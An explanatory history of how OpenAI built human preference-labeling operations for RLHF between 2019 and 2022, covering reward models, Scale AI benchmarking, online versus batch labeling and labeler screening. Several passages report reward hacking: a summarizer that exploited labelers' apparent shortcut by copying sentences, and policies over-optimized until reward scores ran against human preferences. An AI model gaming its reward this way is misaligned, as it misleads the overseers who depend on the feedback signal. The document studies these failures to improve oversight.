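# Building human preference-labeling operations for language models, 2019 to 2022

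## What preference labels are and who had to supply them

A preference label records one person's judgment that one piece of machine-written text is better than another. Between 2019 and 2022 OpenAI, and then other laboratories, paid people to make large numbers of these judgments and trained language models on the results. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and ChatGPT is its best-known product. Someone had to find the labelers, teach them what a good answer was, check their choices and pay them, and researchers had to wait for the labels before training on them. It is hard to say how much calendar time this added, because no laboratory has published a schedule of the work. Any estimate rests on dated papers and announcements, and on what the researchers wrote about their own procedures.

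### Models, prompts and labels

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. To write, the program draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. The text a user supplies at the start is called the prompt. Developers first fit the model to a very large body of writing, much of it from the internet, in a stage called pretraining.

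A pretrained language model continues text, which is not quite the same as doing what someone asks. Jan Leike of OpenAI gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). If a user asks GPT-3, the large model OpenAI released in 2020, to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, it might reply with something about the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it is predicting the pattern of a random webpage. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further with the help of labelers, began its answer with "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw". The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), distinguishes the objective of predicting the next token on a webpage from the objective of following the user's instructions helpfully and safely.

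Labelers supplied demonstrations and comparisons. A demonstration is an answer that a labeler writes for the model to imitate. For ChatGPT, people wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant (OpenAI, 2022). In a comparison, a labeler reads two or more outputs for the same prompt and says which is better.

Demonstrations, the more obvious choice, were not enough. A model that imitates demonstrations learns to assign high probability to each token of the human-written text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that this objective does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice of synonym, and that it pushes the model towards poor demonstrations as well as good ones. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) added that imitation is unlikely to make a model much better than the people it imitates.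 Comparisons are less demanding for labelers, who only have to recognize the better answer and need not be able to write it.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues found in early experiments for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) that people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently when giving absolute scores. They also found that comparisons were almost as useful as absolute scores in tests on artificial tasks.

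Comparisons can be hard too. Stiennon and colleagues published one that divided their labelers, between two summaries of a Reddit post. The writer dreads shopping for a wedding dress because her mother left when she was 14 and she fears breaking down in front of her future mother-in-law. According to Summary A, she doubts whether to try on dresses at all and whether her bridal party can get things done. According to Summary B, she expects to turn into "a blubbering baby" and offend her mother-in-law. Summary A is inaccurate, since she never quite says that she doubts whether to try on dresses. Summary B is accurate but misses most of what troubles her. Four labelers chose A and three chose B. The researchers picked this case out of ten to show the conflict between accuracy and coverage, so it is harder than average, but labelers had to settle such conflicts as part of the job.

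### The training loop

The 2020 summarization project is a convenient example of the loop. The researchers took a pretrained model and trained it to imitate the short summaries Reddit users write of their own posts. Reinforcement learning researchers call the model being trained the policy, a general term for a rule that selects actions. Here, each action is the choice of a token. One round went as follows.

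1. For each post, the researchers drew summaries from several sources, among them the current policy, the starting model and the original human-written summary, and sent pairs of them to the labelers in a large batch.
2. The labelers chose the better summary in each pair.
3. The researchers fitted a reward model to those choices. This is a copy of the language model with a new final layer, so that it returns a single number for a post and its summary where the original returned probabilities for the next token. A higher number means that a labeler would be more likely to prefer the summary.
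4. They trained the policy to write summaries with high numbers, using an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO).

They could then draw fresh summaries from the improved policy and go round again.

A reward model is needed because training produces far more outputs than people can feasibly judge. In the 2019 experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, the policy produced two million outputs in one training run. The reward model learned from at most 60,000 human judgments and used them to score the outputs that people had not judged.

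Fitting it takes one short formula. Write x for the prompt, y₁ for the output that the labeler chose, y₂ for the one the labeler rejected, and r for the number that the reward model returns. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

loss = −log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

averaged over all the comparisons. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. So the formula takes the difference between the two rewards, reads it as the log odds that a labeler would choose y₁, and imposes a penalty that grows as the probability of the actual choice shrinks.

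Suppose, for example, that the reward model gives one summary 1.2 and the other 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that a labeler will choose the first summary 69% of the time. If the labeler chooses it, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If the labeler chooses the second summary, the difference becomes −0.8, the probability of that choice is 0.31, and the loss is about 1.17. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss. The adjustment is proportional to 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second, so it is more than twice as strong in the second. If the two rewards were equal, the loss would be about 0.69 whichever summary the labeler chose.

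The loss depends only on differences between rewards, so adding ten to every reward would not change it. Stiennon and colleagues therefore shifted the rewards so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

Other projects showed labelers more than two outputs. Ziegler and colleagues asked for the best of four, since a person who has read a long prompt may as well judge several answers to it. Their loss is the negative logarithm of the ratio of e^r for the chosen output to the sum of e^r over all four (the formula in the paper lacks the minus sign). With two outputs, it reduces to the loss above. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine outputs. A ranking of K outputs contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four outputs give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. But the pairs from one ranking are closely related, and when the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the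 reward model overfitted, meaning that it fitted its training examples at the expense of new ones. They solved this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt in one training step.

The last step, training the policy, limits how far the policy drifts from the starting model. An output's score is its reward minus β log(π/π₀), where π is the probability that the policy now gives the output, π₀ is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β is a small constant, 0.05 in the main runs of Stiennon and colleagues. If the policy has become 20 times as likely as the starting model to write a summary, the deduction is 0.05 × log 20, or about 0.15, so a reward of 1.2 becomes a score of 1.05.

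The brake is necessary because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to what labelers have judged. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by training a series of policies against an earlier reward model, some lightly and some heavily, and asking labelers to compare the results with the human-written summaries. Light training improved the summaries, but with heavier training labelers liked them less and less, and eventually the reward model's scores ran opposite to the labelers' preferences. The remedy is to collect new comparisons of what the policy now writes, so any estimate of time needs to include labeling in every round, not only at the beginning.

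Real projects didn't follow the loop exactly. Stiennon and colleagues changed their procedures as labels accumulated and had no systematic plan for which models to sample from. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons came from models trained only on demonstrations. The best WebGPT model skipped the fourth step and instead generated 64 answers to each question and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Like all these projects, it still depended on comparisons.

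### Why a fixed metric would not do

If a formula could have measured the quality of a summary, the researchers could have trained the policy on that formula without hiring anyone. Researchers had for years used two formulas, ROUGE and BLEU, as rewards. ROUGE, the usual one for summaries, measures how many words and word sequences an output shares with a human-written reference text, and BLEU is a similar measure for translation.

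Counting the words a summary shares with a reference can favor a wrong summary over a correct one. Suppose, as an invented example, that the reference is "My sister borrowed my car and crashed it." The sentence "I borrowed my sister's car and crashed it" has most of the same words but blames the wrong person. "She wrecked my vehicle after I lent it to her" is correct but has almost none of them. Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward models on this kind of reversal by swapping the roles of the people in human-written summaries. The larger model scored the correct version higher 97.2% of the time.

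Reference texts also have faults. The standard collection of news summaries, from CNN and the Daily Mail, uses the highlights that the sites printed with each article, but labelers tended to prefer the article's first three sentences to these highlights. Stiennon and colleagues suspected a mistake and looked at 143 of these judgments, 20 of which favored the opening sentences by a wide margin. In 13 of the 20, the highlights left out a key point, often because they were written for readers who had seen the headline, and in 10 they contained information that was not in the article. A model trained to maximize overlap with such highlights will learn to reproduce their errors.

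A metric also tends to become a less reliable measure of quality once a model trains on it. Ziegler and colleagues cited earlier work in which training on ROUGE alone had harmed the quality of the summaries. Stiennon and colleagues found that quality peaked sooner, and at a lower level, when they optimized ROUGE than when they optimized their reward model. Reward models also fail when optimized too heavily, as the experiment with harder training showed, so their advantage here is one of degree. But unlike ROUGE, they can be refitted to new human judgments.

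No metric existed for most of what people wanted from a general assistant. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) contrasted video games, where a program can compute the training signal, with the many useful tasks where an accurate signal has to come from a person. The requests customers sent to OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API) were largely of the second kind. Ouyang and colleagues counted about 57% of them as open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% as classification or question answering, where automatic scoring works best. A request for a story about a bear at the beach, for example, has no single correct answer to score against. OpenAI wrote in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that it used human preferences because the problems were complex and subjective, and simple automatic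 metrics did not fully capture them.

### The jobs in a labeling operation

The researchers could judge outputs themselves, and often did. Stiennon and colleagues defined their goal as summaries that were good by their own judgment, but they could make only a limited number of comparisons, so they hired labelers. Because the labelers were standing in for the researchers, much of the work went into getting the two groups to choose alike.

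A labeling operation first had to find people, through a freelancing platform or through a vendor, a company that supplies labelers or finished labels. In 2019 OpenAI bought finished labels from one vendor, Scale AI, which also handled most of the other jobs. The next step was screening, usually with a set of trial tasks. Before writing instructions, the researchers had to work out what they meant by a good output. Stiennon and colleagues made many comparisons themselves and argued over the disagreements with a few early labelers before drafting anything. New labelers needed training, with feedback on practice items, and an interface that displayed the texts and recorded their choices. For the 2020 project, the researchers built their own website, which could assign different comparisons to different people and stored the results in a central database.

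Quality checks continued throughout the labeling. Teams usually gave some of the same items to several labelers, or to a labeler and a researcher, and measured how often they agreed. How labelers are paid also affects how carefully they read. Stiennon and colleagues paid by the hour rather than by the comparison, which removes one reason to rush.

Some of these jobs must be done in order. A laboratory needs instructions before it can train labelers, and it has to check a small batch of labels before it can trust a large one. Other jobs overlap. Ouyang and colleagues kept revising their instructions throughout the InstructGPT project, as they found passages that confused people and became clearer about what they wanted to measure.

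### The main projects

OpenAI ran all six projects below. The dates are those of publication or release, and the work began earlier, in some cases much earlier. OpenAI had an InstructGPT model trained only on demonstrations in its API by January 2021, a year before the announcement in the table. The day given for the 2019 work is when OpenAI published *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a plain-language account of the experiments. The day for ChatGPT comes from HISTORY.com's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025).

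| Date | Project | What the model learned to do | Main account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2019 | Style and summarization | Continue a story in a cheerful or vividly descriptive way; summarize Reddit posts and news articles | Ziegler and colleagues |
| 2 September 2020 | Summarization | Summarize Reddit posts | Stiennon and colleagues |
| September 2021 | Book summaries | Summarize whole novels, section by section | Wu and colleagues |
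| December 2021 | WebGPT | Search the web and answer questions with references | Nakano and colleagues |
| 27 January 2022 | InstructGPT | Follow written instructions of many kinds | Ouyang and colleagues |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | Hold a conversation | OpenAI |

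## Labeling through a vendor: OpenAI and Scale AI in 2019

For the 2019 work on style and summarization, Ziegler and colleagues wrote short instructions and labeled some examples themselves. Their vendor, Scale AI, did most of the remaining labeling, and the researchers used its labels to train a version of GPT-2. The service was fast and worked well for the style tasks. For summarization, it resulted in a model that mostly copied sentences from the source text. The researchers disliked this copying, although the labelers rated it well.

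### The request, the instructions and the examples

OpenAI's software sent each request to Scale's API as one prompt with four outputs. The API returned a number from 0 to 3 identifying the output a labeler picked as best. The reply had no place to give a reason or to mark two outputs as equally good.

The amount of reading behind that number varied a lot. In the style tasks, the prompt was a book excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens and each of the four continuations added at most 24, so a labeler read at most about 160 tokens. A Reddit post or news article could run to 500 tokens and each of its four summaries to 75, for a total of 800. The researchers tried to keep the items natural to read, for example by choosing book excerpts that began and ended with a period and cutting off each continuation at a period.

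All the instructions together would fit on a page. For the cheerful style, labelers were to consider the moods of the characters and the narrator as well as the events, and to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative even if its tone was positive. For the descriptive style, they were to count physical details, such as how a scene looks or smells, and ignore abstract facts. A good summary of a Reddit post was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, while a bad one included information not in the post. A news summary was also bad if it contained quotations that did not appear word for word in the article, but labelers had no instructions about copying for any of the tasks.

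These brief rules left a lot open, so the researchers also gave Scale about 100 comparisons they had made themselves (about 50 for the style tasks). Labelers were supposed to learn the rest of the task from these examples.

### How Scale AI tested the labelers

Scale first taught the task to a small number of labelers it already trusted. They judged a large set of items made from the starting model's outputs. When several of them chose the same output for an item, Scale kept that item as a benchmark, to be used as a test question with a known answer. It then mixed the benchmarks in with the real items it sent to freelancers. Scale's software continually estimated each freelancer's reliability and adjusted how often that person received test questions. Scale dropped freelancers who did badly. It also occasionally compared labels with a few that the researchers had supplied.

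A patent that Scale filed in December 2019, *Automatic Benchmarking of Labeling Tasks* (Herman, Bubna and colleagues, 2022), describes the general method in more detail. It covers many kinds of labeling, including drawing boxes around objects in pictures, and does not mention OpenAI. But Ziegler and colleagues thank two of the inventors, Akshat Bubna and Shariq Hashme, for their work on the data, so the two systems are probably closely related. In the patent, new labelers must pass a series of benchmark items before they receive any real work. They continue to get benchmarks as they work, and recent scores count for more than old ones. Labelers whose scores fall get practice items with feedback and, if that does not help, less work of that kind.

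The inventors also planned for faulty benchmarks. If too many people get a benchmark item wrong, the software flags it for a reviewer, who can withdraw it and cancel its effect on everyone's scores. Where 98% of the real items have the same answer, the benchmarks are meant to have an even mix of answers, so that a labeler who always gives the common one will fail.

Preference labels are hard to use in a system like this because it needs items with known answers. Herman and colleagues suggest, for one type of text task, that a benchmark might require 80% of labelers to agree. When labelers disagree, the software checks whether the better ones agree with each other. If they do, it treats the item as difficult but still usable as a benchmark; otherwise it makes no benchmark from it. This works for items with clear answers, such as a picture of a chair, but OpenAI's researchers, choosing the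 best of four outputs, agreed with each other only about 60% of the time. Requiring agreement would therefore have excluded many of the close decisions, and a freelancer could have scored well on the benchmarks while being careless about the rest. This is an inference from how the items were chosen, and neither company published benchmark scores that would test it.

Ziegler and colleagues noted a further weakness. The benchmark items came from the starting model. At the beginning of training the real items did too, so nobody could tell the two apart. As the policy changed, its outputs looked less and less like the benchmarks, so an attentive freelancer might have learned to recognize the benchmark items.

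Labeling quality had been even harder to check in an earlier version of the task, in which labelers rated each output from 1 to 10. Two good labelers could use the scale differently, so their scores needed adjusting before comparison. When most scores clustered on a few values, such as 7 and 8, simple strategies could get past the filter. Labelers' standards also drifted as the policy changed and they got used to its outputs.

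For 5% of the queries, the researchers collected answers from five different labelers to estimate how often labelers agreed. OpenAI's label counts include these repeats. Every 100 queries would yield 120 labels, with one label each for 95 queries and five each for the other 5. At that rate, 60,000 labels cover about 50,000 different queries.

The counts exclude freelancers' answers to test questions and the labels Scale discarded because their labelers proved unreliable. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that this extra work could easily exceed the labeling used in a short training run, but it was modest in their longer runs. Scale could also spread this work over several tasks once it had identified consistently good labelers.

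### Labels within half an hour

The researchers initially believed they had to collect labels while the policy was training, so that the reward model kept up with the policy's changing output. They called this online data collection.

A formula set the pace. Write L₀ for the number of labels in hand at the start, L for the total planned, and N for the two million outputs that the policy produced in a full run. Before the policy could produce output number n, the system needed

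labels = L₀ + (L − L₀) × (1 − (1 − n/N)²)

and if it had fewer, training paused. Suppose, as an illustration, that a run started with 10,000 labels and was to end with 60,000. A quarter of the way through it would need about 31,900, and halfway through 47,500, so most of the demand came early. The software kept at least 1,000 requests waiting at Scale so that labelers would not run out of work. After the initial fit, it refitted the reward model 19 times during the run, each time from scratch on all the labels so far.

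OpenAI also used some of the requests to check progress. These contained two outputs from the starting model and two from the current policy, and the labelers' choices gave a running estimate of how often the policy's outputs were better.

Late labels could therefore stop the whole run. OpenAI reported that a label usually arrived about 30 minutes after the sample was generated. Scale AI described the job in a blog post on 12 November 2019. The company was already labeling millions of text and image items a day, but it had not handled subjective questions on such a tight deadline before. It said the difficulty was maintaining label quality without having labelers check each other's work.

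The fullest figures come from a third-party summary of that post, Scale AI's *How to Label 1M Data Points/Week*, on a website that collects companies' customer stories. According to the summary, OpenAI needed labels in under 30 minutes, at about 5,000 an hour, and Scale met both targets. The turnaround time matches OpenAI's figure. The hourly rate comes from Scale's account of its own success, so it is better read as the capacity Scale offered than as a measured average.

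At 5,000 labels an hour, 60,000 labels would take 12 hours. An online run could have taken much longer, because labelers had to wait for the policy to write the outputs they judged. Still, building the system and finding out what was wrong with the labels probably took far longer than choosing between summaries, though nobody has published the dates.

Labels were needed too quickly for the usual quality checks, which repeat the work or pass it through several stages of review. Scale relied on benchmarks instead, along with monitoring, audits and mock projects for testing changes safely. In a testimonial on Scale AI's *Text* product page, Geoffrey Irving, one of the OpenAI researchers, praised the company for adapting its quality checks to OpenAI's needs. The paper he co-wrote also acknowledges that effort but describes the result less favorably.

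Scale needed to see a number of a labeler's answers before it could be confident that the person was doing poor work. Meanwhile, that person's labels were going to OpenAI, so the reward model might already have learned from them by the time Scale caught the problem. Ziegler and colleagues also found it difficult to maintain quality over long periods, and they often discovered a decline only after a training run had finished, sometimes well after.

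Online collection slowed the researchers' work too. Labeling, fitting the reward model and training the policy ran together in one distributed system, and a bug in any part could break the rest. To debug an online run, the researchers often had to switch to a simpler setup, such as fitting the reward model alone, and then switch back.

One bug shows how little contact there was between the labelers reading the outputs and the researchers running the training. A code change reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy learned to write what labelers liked least. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the text stayed fluent. Because the instructions told labelers to reject sexually explicit text, the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and found out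 when the run was over. They later suggested letting any labeler stop a run, as workers on a Toyota assembly line can stop production by pulling a cord.

### Summaries that copied

The style tasks needed few labels to get good results. Labelers preferred continuations from the model trained on 5,000 comparisons to those from the starting model for 88% of excerpts in the cheerful style and 86% in the descriptive one. Using 20,000 comparisons or collecting them online made almost no difference.

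Summarization looked like a greater success before the researchers compared the model with human writers. The table gives results for the main model, which they trained on 60,000 labels for each kind of text. For each of the first three rows, Scale's labelers judged summaries of 1,024 texts, with three people voting on each. The researchers judged accuracy themselves, on 30 texts of each kind.

| Result | Reddit posts | News articles |
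|---|---|---|
| Labelers preferred the model to the human-written summary | 96% | 84% |
| Labelers preferred the model to the text's first three sentences | 45% | 40% |
| Labelers preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summary | 97% | 89% |
| Model copied whole sentences | 71% | 98% |
| Model's summary was accurate | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

In 2019, labelers preferred a small language model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time. The model was very unlikely to be that much better than people at summarizing, and Ziegler and colleagues called the result worrying. They found that the model was mostly copying. In a typical case, the article was about a solar-powered plane stuck in China. The human-written summary said that the plane was trying to fly around the world without fuel and was meant to prove the power of renewable energy. The model copied two sentences from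 the article about the weather and the length of the delay.

The model copied its first three words from the opening of 28.3% of Reddit posts, but from only 0.2% of posts that began with a greeting or filler word such as "hi" or "okay". The starting model also skipped these openings, so the researchers could not treat this selectivity as evidence that the reward model had learned anything beyond rewarding copying.

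Copying kept the summaries truthful. The starting model's summaries were accurate for only 6 of 30 Reddit posts and 6 of 30 news articles. A model trained to imitate human-written summaries was accurate for 8 of the Reddit posts and 19 of the news articles, because it paraphrased badly, often swapping names or running sentences together. Labelers were supposed to reject invented information and had no instruction against copying, so their preference for copied sentences was partly what the researchers had asked for. When the starting model occasionally copied a sentence, the result was accurate and labelers chose it, so training made copying more common.

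This explains why copying beat bad paraphrase, but not why labelers also preferred copied text to human-written summaries, which OpenAI considered accurate and better at conveying the overall message. The researchers thought labelers wanted to work quickly. Checking whether a sentence appears in the source is easy, but deciding which of four summaries covers the important points means reading everything, so a labeler could save time by choosing whichever summary copied.

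The evidence for this shortcut is indirect. The researchers inferred it from the labelers' choices and wrote only that the model "may be exploiting" it. Those choices may also have had other causes. For news, the human-written summaries were website highlights, in which Stiennon and colleagues later found faults. Length may have mattered too, since a longer summary has room for more of the story. The model's summaries shown to labelers ran to between 55 and 75 tokens, and the researchers cut the three-sentence extracts in a similar way, but the human-written summaries had no such minimum. The labelers' choices on Reddit are the hardest to justify, because the first three sentences of a post can easily give only the setting, yet labelers preferred them to the writer's own summary almost every time.

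One likely reason the benchmarks didn't catch this is that they came from the starting model, which seldom copied. In that model's output, 96.3% of the sentences in Reddit summaries and 91.7% of those in news summaries were new, so few benchmark items could have contained a copied sentence. Where one did, choosing it would probably have been correct, because the starting model's own sentences were often wrong. A labeler using the shortcut would therefore have been unlikely to fail the test.

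The final evaluation could not catch it either, because the same workforce that had supplied the training labels judged the results under the same instructions. Ziegler and colleagues warned that this was "perilous". A high score showed that the model had learned what the labelers would choose, but not that they were choosing good summaries. The researchers had routinely checked outputs themselves during the project, but they felt uneasy about publishing their own judgments as results and did so only for the 30-text accuracy check. The evaluation took about 67,600 judgments (11 pairings on each of two datasets, with 1,024 texts per pairing and three labelers per text), more than had gone into training the main model on either dataset.

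### The diagnosis and the move to batches

The researchers concluded that label quality had limited their results and that collecting labels online had made the quality worse. Their comparison of models trained on different numbers of labels offers weak support for this. On Reddit posts, labelers preferred the model trained on 60,000 labels to one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time. The researchers attributed that to noise, and more labels did improve ROUGE scores.

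It is less clear how much of the problem came from the half-hour deadline. Because the researchers expected online collection to be crucial, they had Scale work to the same deadline even for experiments that did not need it. They never compared hurried labels with labels that someone had had time to check. Even without the deadline, a careless labeler would have been hard to distinguish from a careful one, because honest labelers weigh accuracy and coverage differently. Ziegler and colleagues proposed asking labelers to describe what was wrong with a summary, or to correct it, since two people who disagree about which problem is worst may still agree that both problems are real.

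The researchers were reluctant to abandon online labels, which were collected during training. In the main comparison, labelers preferred the model trained with online labels to one trained only on judgments of the starting model's outputs, by 64% to 36% on Reddit posts and 65% to 35% on news. The researchers warned that results varied widely between training runs and that repeating runs with human labelers was expensive.

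Their compromise was to collect labels in batches, as OpenAI did for summarization the following year, and to keep the reward model fixed while the policy trained. Each batch could take far longer than half an hour, which left time to find bad labels before training on them. The researchers could also work on one part of the system without running the others.

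## Recruiting, screening and training labelers, 2020 to 2022

For the 2020 summarization project, OpenAI took over most of the recruiting, training and dismissing of labelers, which Scale AI had done in 2019. Stiennon and colleagues collected labels in batches and aimed to keep a "hands-on relationship" with the labelers. They still recruited some through Scale, and found others through Lionbridge, another labeling service, and Upwork, a website where businesses hire freelancers directly.

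### How OpenAI trained its summary labelers

The procedure grew stricter during the project, so the earliest labelers probably went through less of it than later ones. The researchers drafted instructions only after comparing many summaries themselves and discussing disagreements with a few early labelers.

Labelers who judged summaries of Reddit posts got a description of the site, a table translating its slang, a worked example of a comparison and a list of six qualities to look for. A good summary captured the essence of the post, was clear, contained the same information, served the same purpose, was concise and kept the same style. The researchers generally gave more weight to qualities near the top of the list, but they offered no formula for combining them and told labelers they would learn this through practice and feedback. In 2019, labelers had favored copied opening sentences.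 Under these instructions, such a sentence could still be accurate and clear, but labelers should have judged it worse at capturing the essence if it left out the writer's main problem.

Trying the instructions on a few people first helped the researchers find gaps. In a separate task, labelers scored summaries from 1 to 7 on accuracy, coverage, coherence and overall quality. The researchers scored some summaries themselves, wrote a guide and had a few labelers test it before bringing in the rest. They ended the guide with answers to the first labelers' questions. The accuracy scale seems to have puzzled people. A summary could score at most 5 if it included any statement, however small, that was not in the post, and a 7 meant no errors, so it was unclear when to give a 6. The researchers added a note referring confused labelers to the answers.

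Recruits then went through paid training, where they all labeled the same set of summaries. After some of the comparisons, they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept those who reached a minimum speed and a minimum rate of agreement with the researchers, but Stiennon and colleagues did not publish either figure. OpenAI now paid by the hour, so slow work cost it money. Labelers had been suspected of hurrying in 2019, but a recruit who skimmed the posts to go faster still had to agree with the researchers often enough to pass.

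Before seeing the post, labelers read each summary on its own and wrote down what they took it to mean. Stiennon and colleagues called these notes "naive interpretations" and found that they exposed ambiguities a labeler might miss after reading the post. Suppose a summary reads "My brother told my roommate that he had to move out." A labeler who has read the post knows who is moving and may not notice that the summary leaves it unclear. The extra writing must have slowed the work, but it fitted the researchers' definition of quality, which was how faithfully a summary conveyed the post to someone who could read nothing else. Labelers then read the post and recorded both their preference and their confidence in it on a single nine-point scale.

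The researchers built their own website because they had hired and trained their own labelers instead of using a crowdsourcing site such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, which offers small tasks to a large pool of workers. Their site had a different layout for each kind of task and space for labelers to raise concerns about a question or explain a decision. These explanations, which Scale's API had not provided in 2019, helped the researchers confirm that labelers had sensible reasons for preferring the opening sentences of news articles to the highlights.

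Labelers could also talk to the researchers, and to each other, in a shared chat room. The researchers held office hours and occasionally had one-on-one video calls with labelers to go over points of disagreement. Between 10% and 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool. This overlap let the researchers roughly measure each labeler's quality and find disagreements to show labelers so that they could improve.

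The researchers also checked whether labelers' standards shifted slowly as new people joined and experienced labelers got used to the task. In most batches, they included some comparisons of one fixed type, between human-written summaries and summaries from a model trained only to imitate them. A large change in how often labelers chose the human-written summaries would probably have meant that their standards had changed, but the rate stayed about the same throughout.

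OpenAI kept good labelers for the whole project and dismissed the weakest. Labelers eventually agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. It is hard to tell which steps produced this agreement, because nobody tested them separately, and the researchers had also dropped the half-hour deadline and cut the number of summaries in each question from four to two. Dismissals may have mattered less than training, since excluding labels from people with lower agreement rates did not make the reward model more accurate.

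Stiennon and colleagues listed the researcher time needed to ensure quality as a limitation of their method. They also thanked a colleague, Beth Barnes, for helping with the hiring.

### Second opinions on book summaries

Wu and colleagues kept many of the same labelers for the next project, summarizing novels. All of the labelers were fluent in English, and most were native speakers. Those who had worked on Reddit posts already knew how to compare summaries, but the new task had additional rules. For instance, summaries had to follow on from the summary of the preceding passage, and summaries of long stretches of a book were supposed to describe larger themes and developments where possible, not just list events.

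In the Reddit project, labelers had tended to prefer longer summaries, and the researchers had to correct their results for length afterwards. Labelers of book summaries followed a new rule. They imagined that each summary had a budget equal to its own length, then judged whether, for example, a 100-token summary used its budget better than a 200-token one. Wu and colleagues found that length then had no significant effect on the judgments, so they did not need to correct for it.

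The researchers also had labelers check each other's work. A second labeler often gave detailed feedback on a finished task, and the first could respond. Both might learn from the exchange, and the researchers did not have to write every correction themselves. However, the reviewer also had to read the passage, which took about two and a half minutes even for the shortest ones.

Feedback was especially valuable here because a confusing summary of one passage could spoil later tasks. The system divided a long book into short passages, summarized each one, then joined those summaries and summarized the result. When people had written the earlier summaries, the labelers who received them could also comment on them. Researchers and labelers kept in touch through Slack.

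### The InstructGPT screening test

Summarizing depends mostly on careful reading, but the InstructGPT labelers would have to handle whatever customers had typed into OpenAI's API, including some toxic, sexual, violent or political requests. Ouyang and colleagues wanted people who would notice such material and respond to it well, so they screened candidates with a four-part test.

1. Candidates flagged sensitive content in a set of prompts and outputs. The researchers had labeled the same set, counting as sensitive anything that could cause strong negative feelings, and measured how often each candidate agreed with them.
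2. Candidates ranked several outputs for each of a number of customers' prompts, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own.
3. Candidates wrote answers to a small number of sensitive prompts that called for nuance. The researchers scored each answer from 1 to 7 and averaged the scores.
4. Candidates said for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

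The last part substituted for choosing people by background. The researchers wanted a team that could collectively recognize offensive content about many different groups, but they could not legally hire contractors on demographic criteria. Instead, they asked candidates about their knowledge and chose among them using anonymized results.

They set soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on both flagging and ranking, and an average of 6 out of 7 on the written answers. The final choice was a matter of judgment, partly because nobody could score the self-assessment objectively.

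Sampling error is another reason not to apply such a cutoff rigidly. Ouyang and colleagues do not say how many items the test contained. If it had 50 separate comparisons, a candidate whose long-run rate of agreement with the researchers was 75% would score between 70% and 80% about two-thirds of the time. That candidate would fail a strict 75% cutoff about half the time.

The screening test also set a high bar for agreement with the researchers. In the summarization project, the researchers had agreed with each other on only about 73% of the comparisons used to check them. That figure is not directly comparable with the agreement required of candidates, because customers' requests may have been easier or harder to judge. Still, candidates had to share many of the researchers' preferences to be hired. The InstructGPT paper acknowledges that the model learned the preferences of the researchers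 as well as the labelers, since the researchers wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases. As a check, the researchers hired a separate group from the same sources without the screening test, and used this group only to evaluate the models.

The main team had about 40 members, hired through Upwork and Scale. Ouyang and colleagues kept it small because it was easier to communicate closely with a few people who did the work full-time. As in 2020, new labelers went through training and could ask questions in a shared chat room. The researchers acknowledged that so small a group could not represent everyone who would use the models or be affected by them.

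Some of the InstructGPT labelers already had experience. Six of the 39 labeler names in the InstructGPT paper's acknowledgments also appear among the 36 in the 2020 summarization paper. The 2020 list may be incomplete, so the overlap could be larger.

### Instructions that kept changing

The InstructGPT labelers did a wider range of work than the summary labelers. At first they had to write prompts as well as answers, because customers rarely sent GPT-3 the kind of direct instructions the researchers needed. Some of these prompts could be about anything, as long as the whole set was varied. Others paired an instruction with several example questions and answers. A third kind was based on the uses people had given for the API when they joined its waiting list.

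To compare outputs, labelers first rated each one separately, scoring its overall quality from 1 to 7 and answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction or contained violent content. Then they ranked all the outputs for that prompt, and the researchers encouraged them to mark ties when two were about equally good. Labelers could skip prompts that were too unclear or required expertise they lacked.

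The yes-or-no questions changed as the researchers learned which ones people could answer. At first they asked whether an output was potentially harmful, but they dropped this question because labelers had to speculate about how someone would use the text. For example, an insulting message from a chatbot would be harmful, but the same message could be useful to a developer training a program to detect insults. The researchers replaced the question with narrower ones, including whether the output was inappropriate for a customer assistant, denigrated a protected class or contained sexual content.

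While producing training data, labelers prioritized helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluations, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks. An output could still win if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medical advice. In borderline cases, labelers were to ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant trying to help them.

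Ouyang and colleagues said the evaluation order reflected what they really cared about. Applying it during training would have required deciding when the model should refuse a request, which they left for later work. Labelers therefore judged the finished models by a different standard from the one used to train them, which made the evaluation less circular than the one in 2019.

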